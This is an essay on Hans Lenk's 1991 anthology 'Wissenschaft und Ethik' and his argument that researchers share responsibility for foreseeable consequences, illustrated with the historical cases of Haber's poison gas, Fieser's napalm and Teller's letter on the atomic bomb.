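# Hans Lenk's anthology "Wissenschaft und Ethik" (1991) and the responsibility of researchers

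## The 1991 anthology and its use in German teaching

*Wissenschaft und Ethik* ("Science and Ethics", 1991) is a German collection of essays on the moral questions that scientific research raises. The philosopher Hans Lenk (1935–2024), who taught in Karlsruhe, edited it for the Stuttgart publisher Philipp Reclam jun. It is part of a long dispute over what researchers are responsible for. Some people hold that scientists are responsible for little beyond producing correct results, while others hold them responsible for nearly every later use of those results. Lenk argued for a position between the two, mostly in his own essays and books from the 1980s onwards.

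The anthology appeared as number 8698 of Reclam's Universal-Bibliothek, a series of cheap pocket editions widely used in German schools and universities. The volumes are very small. Williams (2007), a short book on ethics by the English philosopher Bernard Williams in the same series, measures 96 by 147 millimetres and weighs 66 grams. Lenk's volume is thicker, at more than 400 pages. A teacher can ask a whole class to buy a Reclam book, so it is reasonable to expect that some teachers used this one, though this does not show that they did.

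### What the book contains

The library catalogue lists *Wissenschaft und Ethik* (ISBN 3-15-008698-1) as a collection of essays with references and a bibliography on pages 410 to 413. Its subject headings include professional ethics, experiments on human beings, genetic engineering, technology assessment (estimating a technology's effects before it comes into general use) and "ethical argumentation". The list leans towards medicine, biology and engineering, and neither physics nor weapons has its own heading. This is weak evidence of the book's emphasis, since a librarian chose the headings. They indicate the range of topics, but not how much space each topic gets or what the essays argue.

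Two later works cite specific pages from the beginning and end of the volume, which gives a better view of those parts. Robert Staubmann's diploma thesis at the University of Vienna, *Eine Propädeutik zur Wissenschaftsethik* ("A Propaedeutic to the Ethics of Science", 2008), lists Lenk's introduction (pages 7 to 23). Citing pages 15 and 16, Staubmann writes that the ethics of science does not exist at all as an academic discipline with its own theory, yet in practice has gained a stable place in institutions. He introduces the citation with "compare Lenk", so he is probably paraphrasing him.

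A discipline in the strict sense would have its own axioms or basic principles, but the ethics of science borrows its principles from general moral philosophy. A field can have professorships, commissions and conferences without having principles of its own. The situation had not changed much five years after the anthology, if Karger (1996) is right. In Karger's view, nobody could yet speak of *the* ethics of the sciences. There was only a struggle to examine the ideals of scientists in the light of existing ethical systems, which also tested those systems.

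The other citation is to page 385, near the end of the book. The philosopher Otto Neumaier (2001) gives that page in *Sind Wissenschaftstreibende für die Verwertung ihrer Forschungsergebnisse verantwortlich?* ("Are Scientists Responsible for the Use of Their Research Results?") as his source for a passage from the statutes of the German Physical Society. The passage mentions freedom, truthfulness and dignity, and commits members to being aware that people who work in science are responsible, to an especially high degree, for shaping the whole of human life. The statutes appear only 25 pages before the bibliography, so they very likely belong to an appendix of professional codes.

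Neumaier discusses Lenk's views at length, but he quotes them from a 1986 essay and from Lenk's own 1992 book, *Zwischen Wissenschaft und Ethik* ("Between Science and Ethics"). He uses the 1991 anthology only as the source of a document. Staubmann lists only its introduction. Neither names any contributor besides Lenk, so a reader has to look up the others in the publisher's table of contents, to which the catalogue entry refers. The works of 1986 and 1992 are therefore much better evidence for Lenk's own argument than the anthology.

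### Internal and external responsibility, ethos and ethics

Neumaier quotes the physicists' statutes because they go much further than a view he often hears, that a scientist's only responsibility is to gather, process and pass on data honestly. The German discussion has a pair of terms for the two positions.

*Internal responsibility* covers a researcher's duties to science and to colleagues: clean methods, honest records and publication, and fair treatment of rivals. *External responsibility* covers moral duties to people outside science whom the research or its uses may affect. Lenk describes it as responsibility towards society or humanity as a whole. A chemist who invents measurements violates internal responsibility even if nobody outside the laboratory is harmed. A chemist who keeps faultless records while developing a poison gas has met every internal duty but may still violate external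 responsibility.

Internal and external duties can apply at the same time, as experiments on human beings show. The test subjects are usually not scientists, and the research affects them while it is still going on, so external responsibility can begin with the first trial rather than after publication.

Lenk also separates the ethos of science from ethics proper. The *ethos of science* is the professional code of the scientific community, the rules that its members expect one another to follow. Ethics is the philosophical examination of whether moral rules are justified, regardless of who follows them. According to Staubmann's thesis, the Greek *ethos* first meant the place where people or animals live, then the customs of those who live together, and then the character of an individual. Ethics as a branch of philosophy came later, when thinkers tried to organize commands and prohibitions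 into a system and justify them. A community can thus have a strong ethos and very little ethics if its members know what "one does" but have never asked why.

The distinction between ethos and ethics does not coincide with the distinction between internal and external duties. The statutes of the German Physical Society are a professional code, so they belong to the ethos of science. Yet the same passage of the statutes contains both an internal duty, truthfulness in research, and a clearly external one, responsibility for shaping human life.

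Such a passage may not bind anyone. Neumaier recalls the philosopher Georg Picht's 1967 suspicion that people talk so much about responsibility because the word is vague enough to use without committing themselves. The statutes are open to this suspicion because the passage Neumaier quotes does not specify which consequences a physicist is responsible for, or what a physicist should do about them. A professional code can express external responsibility, but working out what that responsibility involves takes philosophical ethics.

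### The debate of the 1980s

Ten years before the anthology, Lenk thought that German philosophers had hardly started on this work. In *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht*, an essay on technological power, Lenk (1981) complained that searching for the keywords "ethics" and "technology" together found nothing in most databases. He could name one German book from the previous decade titled "Technology and Responsibility", by Hans Sachsse, an industrial chemist. The combination "science and responsibility" turned up more. German nuclear physicists had protested in 1957 against plans to give the West German army nuclear weapons, and an association of scientists grew out of that protest. But Lenk thought the association had criticised particular projects without producing an extended ethical debate.

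He blamed both sides of the university. Engineers and natural scientists perhaps found the subject too vague for exact answers. Philosophers had mostly withdrawn to what he called the "villa quarter of the mind", where they played historical or analytical games far from industrial life. The essay is a polemic, and the keyword search is a rough measure, but it dates the complaint quite precisely, and the complaint was partly about teaching.

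Lenk compared West Germany with the United States. Harvard had revised its undergraduate programme two years earlier and made professional ethics compulsory. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State had begun a three-year project on engineering ethics, and Lehigh University in Pennsylvania ran programmes that connected technology with the humanities. Lenk liked that the American courses started from situations students would meet in their professions and applied ethical theories to them. In West Germany, he wrote, practically nothing had happened at the institutional level. He could point to only one plan, a project on science and ethics that the Werner Reimers Foundation, which supports research, intended to set up.

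The plan became a study group, whose papers appeared from 1984 to 1994 in the series *Ethik der Wissenschaften* ("Ethics of the Sciences"), which Lenk edited with Hansjürgen Staudinger and Elisabeth Ströker. The 1984 volume dealt with philosophical questions and a 1985 volume with physics and chemistry. Lenk himself edited another 1985 volume, on gene biology and psychology, with a title about whether experiments can be humane. Human experiments and genetic engineering are also among the subject headings of the 1991 anthology. The Reclam volume seems to have brought some of the study group's themes to a wider public, though the overlap of topics does not prove that it reprinted any of the group's papers.

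Staubmann discusses in some detail why interest in the subject grew rapidly in these years. Environmental damage and the debate on the limits of growth had broken a long-standing confidence in progress. Until then, government and industry had shaped new technology without much explicit public reflection, but now people wanted to know how to judge it. Philosophers were slow to respond, partly because many looked down on applied ethics. They saw it as the routine application of general principles to particular cases, which they considered less demanding than justifying the principles.

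According to Staubmann, this picture turned out to be too simple. Principles contain key concepts such as human dignity, and techniques like genetic engineering raise cases for which nobody had defined those concepts closely enough. Whoever applies the principle then has to develop it further. This makes applied ethics more respectable as philosophy and explains why the field kept splitting into specialities. In 2008 Staubmann wrote that the concrete problems had moved into medical ethics, bioethics, the ethics of genetics and the ethics of technology, while the ethics of science kept the old question of the scientist's responsibility. Judging by its subject headings, Lenk's anthology still covered these fields in one volume, which reflects the state of the field in 1991.

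The anthology's title was also typical of its time. *Wissenschaft in der Diskussion* ("Science under Discussion"), a collection of lectures from 1980 to 1990, includes a 1985 talk by the theologian Franz Böckle that is also called "Wissenschaft und Ethik", and a 1982 talk by the philosopher Hermann Lübbe on hostility to science and technology. Also in 1991, Helmut Holzhey, Ursula Pia Jauch and Hans Würgler published a collection in Zurich on freedom of research as an ethical and political problem.

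Not everyone welcomed the new demand for ethics. The biologist Hubert Markl's *Wissenschaft*, a 1989 book on the responsibility of research, has one chapter on the freedom and responsibility of science and another on research as a necessity. Staubmann quotes a passage in which Markl mocks an industry of meaning-seekers and know-alls, and talk shows that cannot do without a Cassandra. Markl was willing to discuss responsibility, but he objected to a public mood that held science guilty in advance. Anyone who taught the subject around 1990 had to deal with students on both sides of that dispute.

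### Evidence of use in teaching

Few documents link the anthology itself to teaching. One is Staubmann's thesis, which he wrote for a degree in philosophy and history under the Viennese philosopher Peter Kampits. He used Lenk's introduction to settle a basic question about the field, so a student outside Germany was still using the book 17 years after publication. The thesis does not show whether a lecturer had assigned the book or Staubmann came across it in the library.

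The other document is Lenk's own case study for students, *Zur Verantwortungsfrage in den Naturwissenschaften* ("On the Question of Responsibility in the Natural Sciences"), which appeared in Karlsruhe in 2011 and lists *Wissenschaft und Ethik* in its bibliography. The running text never cites the anthology, so the entry works as a suggestion for further reading. Because Lenk is suggesting a book he edited, the entry is weaker evidence than a reading list by somebody else. Still, it shows that he included the anthology in teaching material 20 years after it came out.

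The case study comes close to the method that Lenk had admired in American courses in 1981. It opens with a provocative remark by the physicist and Nobel laureate Rudolf Mössbauer, who told a student magazine at the University of Karlsruhe in 1994 that one has no responsibility whatsoever in basic research (research that aims at knowledge without a set use). Lenk responds with cases, chiefly the German gas war of 1915 and the American atomic bomb. He then discusses the claim that science is morally neutral and the distinction between discoverers and inventors. The study ends with eleven groups of questions for students, which Lenk does not answer.

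Some of the questions test whether students can explain external and internal responsibility. Others require a moral judgement. Fritz Haber, the chemist who initiated the German use of poison gas, is said to have worked by the motto that a scientist serves humanity in peace and the fatherland in war. Students have to decide whether this was understandable and justified given the nationalism of 1914, and whether anyone could defend it today. The question deliberately includes both "understandable" and "justified", since one can understand an attitude in the context of its time and still find it wrong.

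A further group of questions concerns a weak point in Lenk's own position. He argues that researchers often bear co-responsibility (*Mitverantwortung*), a share in responsibility for an outcome that many people bring about. Students have to consider whether responsibility is diluted when many scientists work on one project, because in the end nobody feels personally responsible, and whether it can be divided at all. Another question is whether, if responsibility requires foreseeability, discoverers are free of all responsibility for later applications because they cannot know in advance what their research will turn up.

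One question concerns the students' own institution, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Lenk points out that it wants research to form a coordinated chain of value creation from basic research to application, and asks whether this changes anything about responsibility or who bears it. He also asks whether the OECD's distinction between pure basic research and basic research oriented towards practical problems is workable. As an assignment, students look up research programmes at universities and large research centres, which lets them check Mössbauer's sharp separation of basic and applied research against actual projects.

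The open ending fits Lenk's 1981 description of philosophy as a subject of problems rather than results. He thought ethics could prepare decisions and sharpen people's awareness of values but could not decide for them.

Other teaching on the same theme is not evidence that the anthology was used. The University of Kassel, for instance, held a lecture series whose contributions Haf collected in *Ethik in den Wissenschaften* ("Ethics in the Sciences"). The series began with what the ethics of science is, should be and can do, and went on to bioethics and the world's energy supply. It shows that a German university taught the subject across several disciplines, but nothing in the programme indicates that Lenk's book was used. University reading lists and school curricula probably name the anthology, given its price and format, but a thesis and a bibliography cannot show how common this was.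 The 1991 book also cannot be identified from the words "Wissenschaft und Ethik" in a course announcement alone, since Böckle had already lectured under that title in 1985.

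## Why researchers share responsibility for foreseeable consequences

Lenk worked out his middle position over four decades in several texts, none of which contains all of it. The earliest version is the 1981 essay on technological power. In *Technikbewertung* ("Technology Assessment"), Lenk and his Karlsruhe colleague Matthias Maring (1996) extended the argument from individuals to companies and professional associations. The fullest version is Lenk's own essay in *Wissenschaftsverantwortung* ("The Responsibility of Science"), a yearbook edited by Mieg, Lenk and Parthey (2020).

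The argument starts from the premise that people ascribe responsibility to one another by norms that go beyond the professional code of science. Power and knowledge bring extra duties, and researchers often have one or both. They therefore share responsibility for harm they can foresee and help avert, though they rarely bear it alone.

Lenk's diagrams of the types of responsibility are the only part of this argument with a direct link to the 1991 anthology. He writes in a 2020 footnote that they also appeared there and that he had probably first published them in 1982. Other footnotes cite the anthology for scandals in science (from page 57) and proposed scientists' oaths (page 402), but not for steps of the argument. The claims about power, strategic position and shared responsibility appear in 1981 and again in 2020, sometimes almost word for word, so Lenk very likely held them in 1991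 too. The six-part definition of responsibility appears in 1996, and Lenk and Maring trace one of the priority rules to 1992. Neither has a documented link to the 1991 volume.

### A relation with six places

Lenk and Maring (1996) treat responsibility as something that people ascribe to each other, unlike a physical property such as weight. A complete ascription must specify six things. Lenk gives the same list in 2020, but it does not appear in the 1981 essay.

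As an illustration (the example is not Lenk's), suppose that a physician tests a new painkiller on forty volunteers:

- Someone is responsible: the physician. Lenk also allows corporations in this place, so the hospital could occupy it too.
- For something: any injury that the drug causes, and also a failure to stop the trial when the first warning signs appear.
- Towards an addressee: the volunteers.
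- Before a judging body: a court, or the hospital's ethics committee.
- By a criterion: the rule that volunteers must know the risks and agree to them.
- Within a field of action: the trial and the care that follows it, but not the rest of the volunteers' medical history.

The addressee and the judging body can differ. Here the physician owes the duty to the volunteers but answers for it to a court. Changing the entries also changes the kind of responsibility. If the addressee is the drug company and the criterion is a contract, the same physician is responsible for delivering results on time. Lenk derives the types of responsibility this way in his essay in Mieg and colleagues (2020). The scheme has no separate entry for time, so one can use the same relation to assign blame afterwards or to prevent harm beforehand.

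Researchers cannot get rid of responsibility by declining it, because other people can ascribe it to them. Lenk (2020) follows the philosopher Elisabeth Ströker, his co-editor in the 1980s, who distinguished between having responsibility, accepting it and being held to it. A person can have responsibility without accepting it, and an angry public can hold someone responsible who is not. Normally, though, people who have responsibility ought to accept it. When Mössbauer told the student magazine that basic researchers have no responsibility, he was stating what he accepted. Whether he was right depends on the norms, which need a separate argument.

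The scheme also reveals a difficulty for Lenk, who writes in 2020 that responsibility towards an abstraction such as humanity remains a metaphor, however effective, and that ethical responsibility is ultimately owed to persons. In a drug trial, researchers can list those persons by name. In basic research, the people whom a result may someday harm are unknown and perhaps not yet born, so the scheme's third place is much harder to fill.

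### Four types of responsibility

Lenk and Maring (1996) distinguish four types of responsibility. Causal responsibility concerns what a person does or fails to do and what results from it. Role responsibility comes with a position, whether its duties are set by contract or only expected. Moral responsibility concerns the well-being of others and applies equally to anyone in a comparable situation. Lenk (2020) calls it "universal-moral" because even the Mafia has a strict morality of its own. Legal responsibility depends on the law in question, and Lenk (2020) says he has not found a clear overview of it, since different areas of law use different concepts.

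His 2020 list is longer and includes educational and "system" responsibility, but these four cover most cases. They often overlap. A physician who gives a volunteer too high a dose has caused an injury, neglected the duties of a trial leader, wronged the volunteer and probably become liable for damages. But a person can also have one kind of responsibility without another, as when parents have to pay for damage that their child caused.

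### Beyond the professional code

Researchers tend to retreat to the ethos of science, Lenk writes in 2020. He thinks this is not enough in two situations.

Researchers share responsibility for foreseeable consequences when, for example, their research directly affects people, as in a drug trial. Lenk (1981) held that anyone who experiments on people has the ordinary responsibility towards them that one human being has towards another. This responsibility is in addition to the duties of a specialist, and it matters most in experiments that offer the subjects no treatment.

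The other situation is the move from research to application. Lenk argued in 2020 that the two have become so closely linked in genetics that one can hardly say where basic research ends. He keeps "pure basic research" and "technical application" as the two ends of a scale but expects most real projects to fall between them. A researcher who relies on the separation would have to show that it holds for their own project.

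Lenk has shown that the professional code is sometimes insufficient, but not how often. He concedes in a 2020 footnote that normal research in physics and chemistry does not raise questions of external responsibility so acutely.

### Power and knowledge

Lenk argued in 1981 and again in 2020 that any duty beyond the professional code falls more heavily on researchers than on other citizens because power and knowledge create obligations. He cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in 1968 that people with special power or knowledge have a special responsibility. Popper thought that new knowledge creates new obligations because only scientists can estimate the side effects of their own work.

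Lenk took the argument from power mainly from Hans Jonas's 1979 book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Imperative of Responsibility"). Jonas starts with parents, who have a duty to care for their child because it depends on them and they control its life, even if they have done nothing wrong. He extends this reasoning to technology, arguing that because human beings can now damage the whole living world and the prospects of later generations, they have a duty to look after both. Kant had taught that "ought" implies "can". Jonas adds that what people have in their power also determines what they ought to protect.

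Lenk (1981) accepted this extension but objected that Jonas wanted it to replace the older responsibility for one's own past actions. Lenk thought people have both. According to Lenk's 2020 essay, Jonas came to agree when the two discussed it. Lenk also rejected a cruder inference from "can" to "ought", that people should build whatever they can. He noted in 1981 that people do not in fact build everything they can, since industry had put only about five per cent of patents into production.

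Lenk usually names power and knowledge together, but knowledge lets a researcher foresee harm, while power lets them avert it. A chemist who knows that a compound is dangerous but has no say in its production can warn people and perhaps refuse to help. A minister who controls the budget but does not understand the chemistry has a duty to ask about it. The principle therefore supports different duties for different people, and does not make scientists responsible for protecting everyone else.

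Popper had said that only natural scientists could foresee the dangers of population growth or rising oil consumption. Lenk objected that these are not purely scientific problems. After Hiroshima, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had praised scientists for learning to think objectively and in large contexts. In 1981 Lenk saw this praise as a drift towards rule by experts. Researchers' special knowledge obliges them to inform the public, but it does not make their moral judgement better than anyone else's.

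### Strategic position, shared responsibility and prevention

Some people can prevent a particular harm much more easily than others. Lenk (1981) imagines a strike by the chemists and engineers who monitor the water supply. Nobody else could quickly take over, so their failure to act would count against them in a way that a passer-by's would not. Lenk calls their position strategic.

He concludes that the researcher's responsibility is a special case of the responsibility that comes with a strategic position. In 2020 he adds that it is both a role responsibility and a moral one, because the position comes with professional tasks and other people's well-being depends on how the researcher carries them out. The conclusion therefore applies only to researchers who hold such a position. A laboratory head who advises a ministry does, but a doctoral student who calibrates instruments for the same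 project may not.

Lenk limits the duty in two ways. It is mostly co-responsibility, because research results usually come from many people and others can use them for good or ill. He also denied, in both 1981 and 2020, that scientists are always causally responsible for what others do with their results, least of all in basic research. In 1981 he wrote that a researcher does share causal responsibility in individual cases, but in 2020 he wrote only that this may be so.

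Researchers also have a duty to prevent harmful effects that they can estimate in advance and avert, as in projects that aim directly at an application. Lenk considers this duty more important than blame after the event. A researcher who bears little blame for the past may still have a duty to act now, for example by warning the public about a newly discovered risk.

### When responsibilities conflict

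An engineer's employer orders them to discharge waste into the Rhine at night. In this example from Lenk's 2020 essay, loyalty to the firm pulls one way, and environmental law and the interests of the public pull the other. Lenk offers twenty priority rules for such conflicts. The first four come largely from American business ethics, especially a 1985 book by Patricia Werhane, and they set an order of steps:

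1. Weigh the moral rights of each affected person before any calculation of benefit.
2. If equally important basic rights conflict and no solution is in sight, look for a compromise that considers everyone equally.
3. Only then choose the option that does the least harm to all parties.
4. Only after that weigh benefits against harms.

Other rules rank the types of responsibility. Moral responsibility generally comes before role responsibility, and the common good comes before particular nonmoral interests. Lenk takes the rule that safety comes before economic considerations from a German industrial standard. Several later rules protect the environment and the options of future generations. Under these rules, the engineer should refuse. They may lose their job for refusing, so Lenk also calls for protection for experts who act morally.

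Lenk and Maring (1996) give an example of a company skipping the first step. The manufacturer of the Ford Pinto calculated whether making its vehicles safer against fire was worth the cost. It valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 destroyed cars at $700 each, about $49.5 million in all. Modifying 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would have cost about $137 million, so on these figures it was not worth it. Lenk and Maring object that the company treated the right to life as one more item in the sum. They add that the calculation was wrong even in business terms, because there were far more accidents than the company assumed and many more people were injured than killed.

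Lenk's rules work well here because the moral ranking is fairly clear, but they help less with basic research. His eighth rule usually puts direct responsibility in the present situation ahead of indirect responsibility for distant effects, though he allows for how severe and lasting those effects are. A basic researcher's responsibility for later applications is nearly always indirect, so a conflicting direct duty, such as one to a patient or a colleague, will usually take precedence unless the possible harm is very great.

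### Does shared responsibility thin out?

Thousands of people may work on a large technical project, each contributing very little. The more people take part, the smaller each person's responsibility seems to become, until it disappears. Lenk and Maring (1996) call this the dilution problem. They distinguish it from the accumulation problem, in which people who do not coordinate cause harm together, although each contribution would be harmless alone. Lenk (1981) had mentioned the pesticide DDT, which accumulates in the food chain. Nobody can assign the resulting harm to one polluter.

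Some evidence suggests that groups behave as the objection predicts. In 2020 Lenk referred to the "risky shift", in which groups make riskier decisions than their members would if each had to answer for the decision alone. He links the effect to a 1968 study by the psychologist James Stoner. According to Lenk, it appeared even in American expeditions on Mount Everest, where the climbers' own lives were sometimes at stake. But this evidence concerns how responsible people feel. The objection depends on the stronger claim that they are less responsible, which Lenk rejects.

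Lenk argues that shared responsibility is "open to participation" and does not shrink when more people share it. In a parliament, for example, every member is responsible for a decision. Financial liability is different, because if ten people jointly owe damages, an eleventh debtor reduces everyone's payment. Yet Lenk also says that participants bear responsibility in proportion to their involvement, their influence or their part in the decision. The two claims are compatible if a person's share depends on their position and not on the number of colleagues. Lenk's own wording is less consistent, since he denies in one 2020 passage that such responsibility is divisible and later refers back to its "divisibility".

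The reply correctly explains why having two thousand colleagues does not excuse a researcher, but it gives a junior member of that team no way to work out how much responsibility they have. Lenk admits that somebody still has to develop workable models.

Holding one person responsible for everything doesn't solve the problem either. In 1984 Lenk asked what use it would be if the head of a nuclear power station resigned after a meltdown. A physicist from Jülich sent him a furious letter, which Lenk quotes in 2020, insisting that the law already defined engineers' responsibility for controlling such accidents and that courts could enforce it. The physicist had a point, because legal duties are much more definite than Lenk's shared ones. Lenk replied that political and legal rules made for individuals are no longer adequate for projects on this scale.

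As part of his alternative, Lenk also holds organisations responsible. Lenk and Maring (1996) argue that a company acts in a secondary sense, through the actions of its members, but that its responsibility is more than the sum of theirs. They discuss the American firm Manville, which produced asbestos in the 1930s knowing that it was making its workers ill, and did not tell them. By the time the case came to court, the board had changed. Nobody could reasonably blame the new directors for their predecessors' actions, yet the firm still seemed to owe the victims something. In Lenk and Maring's account, it had to stay in business and use its profits to compensate them. Legal continuity alone could explain this, since the firm still existed and had assets, so the case makes corporate moral responsibility plausible but does not prove it.

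Lenk and Maring think the main purpose of holding a company responsible is to influence its behaviour. Public shaming can do this where the law cannot. They mention the consumer boycott that stopped an oil company from sinking the Brent Spar platform in the Atlantic in 1995. This practical justification differs from saying that a company deserves blame as a person does. Lenk does not go as far as the American philosopher Peter French, who regards corporations as moral persons.

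Corporate responsibility would dilute responsibility further if individuals could use it as an excuse. Lenk (2020) therefore insists that they must not, and compares this excuse to that of concentration camp guards who claimed to have been only cogs in a machine. An organisation's responsibility always involves some personal co-responsibility. The organisation takes on what no individual could do alone. A professional association, for example, can maintain training standards and keep the public informed about technical risks.

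### How much foresight can one ask for?

The biochemist Ernest Chain argued in 1970 that scientists are not responsible for how their discoveries are used. In his view, science describes nature and is ethically neutral, and politicians decide what to do with the results. A related argument, which Lenk credits to R. Hoffmann in 1981 and to Chain in 2020, is that holding scientists responsible for a discovery means expecting them to know the result before they begin.

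This is a good argument against blaming someone for starting a project. It is much weaker once the result is known, because the scientist can then consider what others might do with it and may still be able to influence them. Scientists who develop weapons know from the start what a weapon is for, so the argument does not support Chain's further claim that even they are not responsible for the destruction. That claim depends entirely on the idea that responsibility belongs to whoever decides to use the weapon.

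Lenk prefers the standard of the philosopher Andrew Belsey, whom he cites in 1981 and 2020. Under this standard, researchers in fields with known risks should estimate the probable results, though nobody can expect them to predict results correctly. If they have good reason to believe that a government would use a discovery to harm people, they should not hand it over. Belsey regards this as part of normal human responsibility, so scientists need no special morality.

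In a 1995 lecture, which Lenk quotes at length in 2020, the Karlsruhe physicist Werner Buckel said that scientists gladly accept responsibility for the good effects of their work and so cannot honestly refuse it for the bad ones. He wanted them to point out all conceivable consequences. Lenk agreed with the general demand but noted in a footnote that nobody could fulfil it in this form, and he inserted the word "possible" into Buckel's summary.

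In 1980 Hermann Lübbe wrote that scientists are hopelessly overburdened if they have to assess the harmful side effects of progress, and that responsibility cannot extend beyond a person's power to act. He thought society has to decide such matters politically, though he accepted that experts are responsible for giving an honest and balanced account of the evidence. Lenk conceded that Lübbe was right in a sense, but denied that being overburdened entitles anyone to do nothing. Both reject the idea that scientists bear sole responsibility, and both want scientists to inform the public. They disagree about whether a scientist in a strategic position must also try to prevent misuse.

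Responsibility is harder to settle when nobody can foresee the harm. Jonas argued that technology's effects now reach further than people's knowledge of them, and that this gap is itself a reason for caution. Lenk took up the idea in 1981, writing that incomplete knowledge of side effects calls for stricter judgement, though not for avoiding every risk. This would sometimes require researchers to hold back because they cannot foresee enough, which goes beyond his own rule that they should avert foreseeable harm. He gives no threshold for when they must hold back.

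## Testing the argument on poison gas, napalm and the atomic bomb

Lenk never specified how much foresight makes a researcher responsible, but he did judge four scientists who recur in his writings. He holds the chemist Fritz Haber plainly responsible for what an army did with his work, distrusts the excuses of Louis Fieser and Edward Teller, and largely clears Otto Hahn of blame. These discussions date from 1992, 2011 and 2020, so we can't tell from them whether the 1991 anthology covers the same cases.

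### Haber at Ypres

On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, in the first large and systematic use of poison gas in war. Lenk (2011), relying on Dietrich Stoltzenberg's biography of Haber, reports that the idea was Haber's own. Soldiers placed steel cylinders along the trenches, each with 20 kilograms of chlorine and a siphon tube. Chlorine is heavier than air, so with the right wind it would sink into the enemy's trenches and drive the men out. Haber accompanied the first attack and ran a large department for gas weapons at his research institute.

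The gas caused the panic he wanted, but the army command had not trusted it enough to keep sufficient reserves ready. A year later both sides were still in their trenches at Ypres. The Germans were now firing shells filled with phosgene and chlorine, but the Allies quickly analysed the mixture and adapted to it.

Haber knew what chlorine does to people, intended the army to use it and helped direct the attack, so there is no dispute that he foresaw the harm. He defended the use of gas as right, and later called the quick death it caused a "humanisation" of war. According to *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work* (Contakes and Jashinsky, 2016), he also argued that Germany's cause was just and that gas would save lives by ending the war sooner, which it did not do. He tried to win over colleagues, including Otto Hahn.

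Some of Haber's contemporaries rejected the defence. The physicist Max Born recalled that Ernest Rutherford refused to come to his house together with Haber, because he would not shake hands with the inventor of gas warfare. Rutherford had worked on weapons himself, but he distinguished acceptable weapons from means of annihilation. Lenk concludes that science had lost its moral innocence by Ypres at the latest.

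### Who commissioned napalm?

Louis Fieser was an organic chemist at Harvard who developed napalm, a petrol gel that sticks to surfaces as it burns. Lenk retells a story about him from the Vietnam War in a 1992 book, as quoted by Neumaier. When Fieser was shown pictures of children with napalm burns, he is supposed to have replied that he had done purely scientific basic research, would do it again and was not following the war. Lenk remarked that it was hard to see what good use napalm could have. Neumaier objected that Lenk never said whether Fieser had worked for the military.

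Fieser (1964) describes in *The Scientific Method* how the National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian research for the American military, recruited him in October 1940 to look for new explosives. In May 1941 he heard about explosions at a factory that made divinylacetylene, a liquid used in paints, and volunteered to find out whether it had a military use. He and his assistant dropped stones on samples that had thickened in the air, and nothing exploded. But the gel stayed sticky while it burned, which gave them the idea of a bomb that would scatter burning lumps.

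That summer the committee told Fieser to work on poison gas instead. He thought gas inhumane and doubted that anyone would use it, but he accepted. While he waited for ventilation hoods, he telephoned his superiors and asked to spend the men and money on incendiaries. They agreed immediately. The incendiary contract came to $359,125. His group first thickened petrol with rubber, then switched to napalm when the rubber ran out. The National Defense Research Committee's *The Manufacture, Properties and Testing of Napalm Soaps* confirms that the work was done under its contract with Harvard and names Fieser as the official investigator.

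The government paid for napalm as a weapon, but Fieser proposed the incendiary work himself. This was not basic research. The telephone call shows that he could get out of an assignment he disliked, which makes it hard to argue that he had no choice.

What Fieser foresaw is less clear. In an interview with the Harvard student newspaper (Lemann 1973, *Napalm's Daddy 31 Years Later*), he said his group had thought of wooden structures and factories, never of using napalm against people. Contakes and Jashinsky don't accept this as an excuse. Germany had been dropping incendiaries on residential areas of London since September 1940, and Britain had been attacking German cities since the end of that year. Both campaigns began before Fieser started his incendiary work.

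The evidence from later in the war is stronger. At a proving ground in Utah, the military repeatedly burned and rebuilt model German and Japanese workers' houses with furniture and children's toys inside. Fieser knew of these tests, though perhaps not of every detail. He was also a driving force behind the "bat bomb", an abandoned plan to burn Japanese cities by releasing bats that carried small incendiaries. Contakes and Jashinsky conclude that he first failed to consider attacks on civilians that he could have anticipated, and later promoted them. The night of the 1945 incendiary raid on Tokyo was perhaps the deadliest in the history of war.

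They concede that Fieser could hardly have foreseen how armies would use napalm after 1945. Lenk's anecdote is about Vietnam, where Fieser's plea of ignorance is strongest. The burning of Japanese cities is a much more serious charge against him.

The anecdote is also incomplete. Fieser told Lemann that he did not regret his work and asked why an investigator should have to judge its uses. Yet in June 1972 he had written to President Nixon to suggest an international agreement against napalm. Nixon's science adviser sent a polite reply, which Fieser called a brush-off. Neumaier thinks Fieser could have influenced the military use of napalm, if only by criticising it in public. One private letter after thirty years is a poor test of that claim. Fieser's influence was surely greatest in 1941, when he chose the project.

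### Teller's letter to Szilard

Edward Teller worked on the American atomic bomb and later led the design of the hydrogen bomb. In public he insisted that scientists are responsible for knowledge and its development but not for how people apply it (Lenk 2011, citing a 1988 magazine interview). Lenk contrasts this with a letter that Teller wrote to the physicist Leo Szilard in July 1945, shortly before the first bomb test, in which he gave up hope of clearing his conscience. In his essay in Mieg and colleagues (2020), Lenk reads the letter as deliberate moral fatalism or defeatism.

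Lenk quotes a German translation, and it differs from the English at an important point. In the German, Teller confesses that a genuine sense of duty *would have* kept him from such work. The original, Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, has "A sense of duty could keep me out of such work." Teller goes on to write that duty could not have drawn him into it against his inclinations. He was explaining his motives: he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He would stop if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but Szilard had not. (The copies disagree slightly. The historian Alex Wellerstein prints "keep working" where this version has "quit working", which fits the context better. His copy bears the date 2 July, as Lenk's does, and the other 4 July.)

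Lenk's excerpts also leave out what Teller called his main point. Teller wrote that the accident of having built the bomb should not give scientists "the responsibility of having a voice in how it is to be used". He wanted the public to learn the facts and decide, and he thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. His public denial contradicts the letter much less than Lenk suggests, because Teller was already making it in 1945, a few lines after writing about his conscience.

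Teller knew how terrible the weapon was, so the question is what he could have done. Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition against using the bomb on Japan, at least until the United States had published its peace terms and given Japan the chance to surrender. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) reminded his colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and said that the bomb's makers would have far less excuse. About sixty scientists in Chicago signed. The United States dropped the bombs anyway, and Teller's signature would probably not have changed that.

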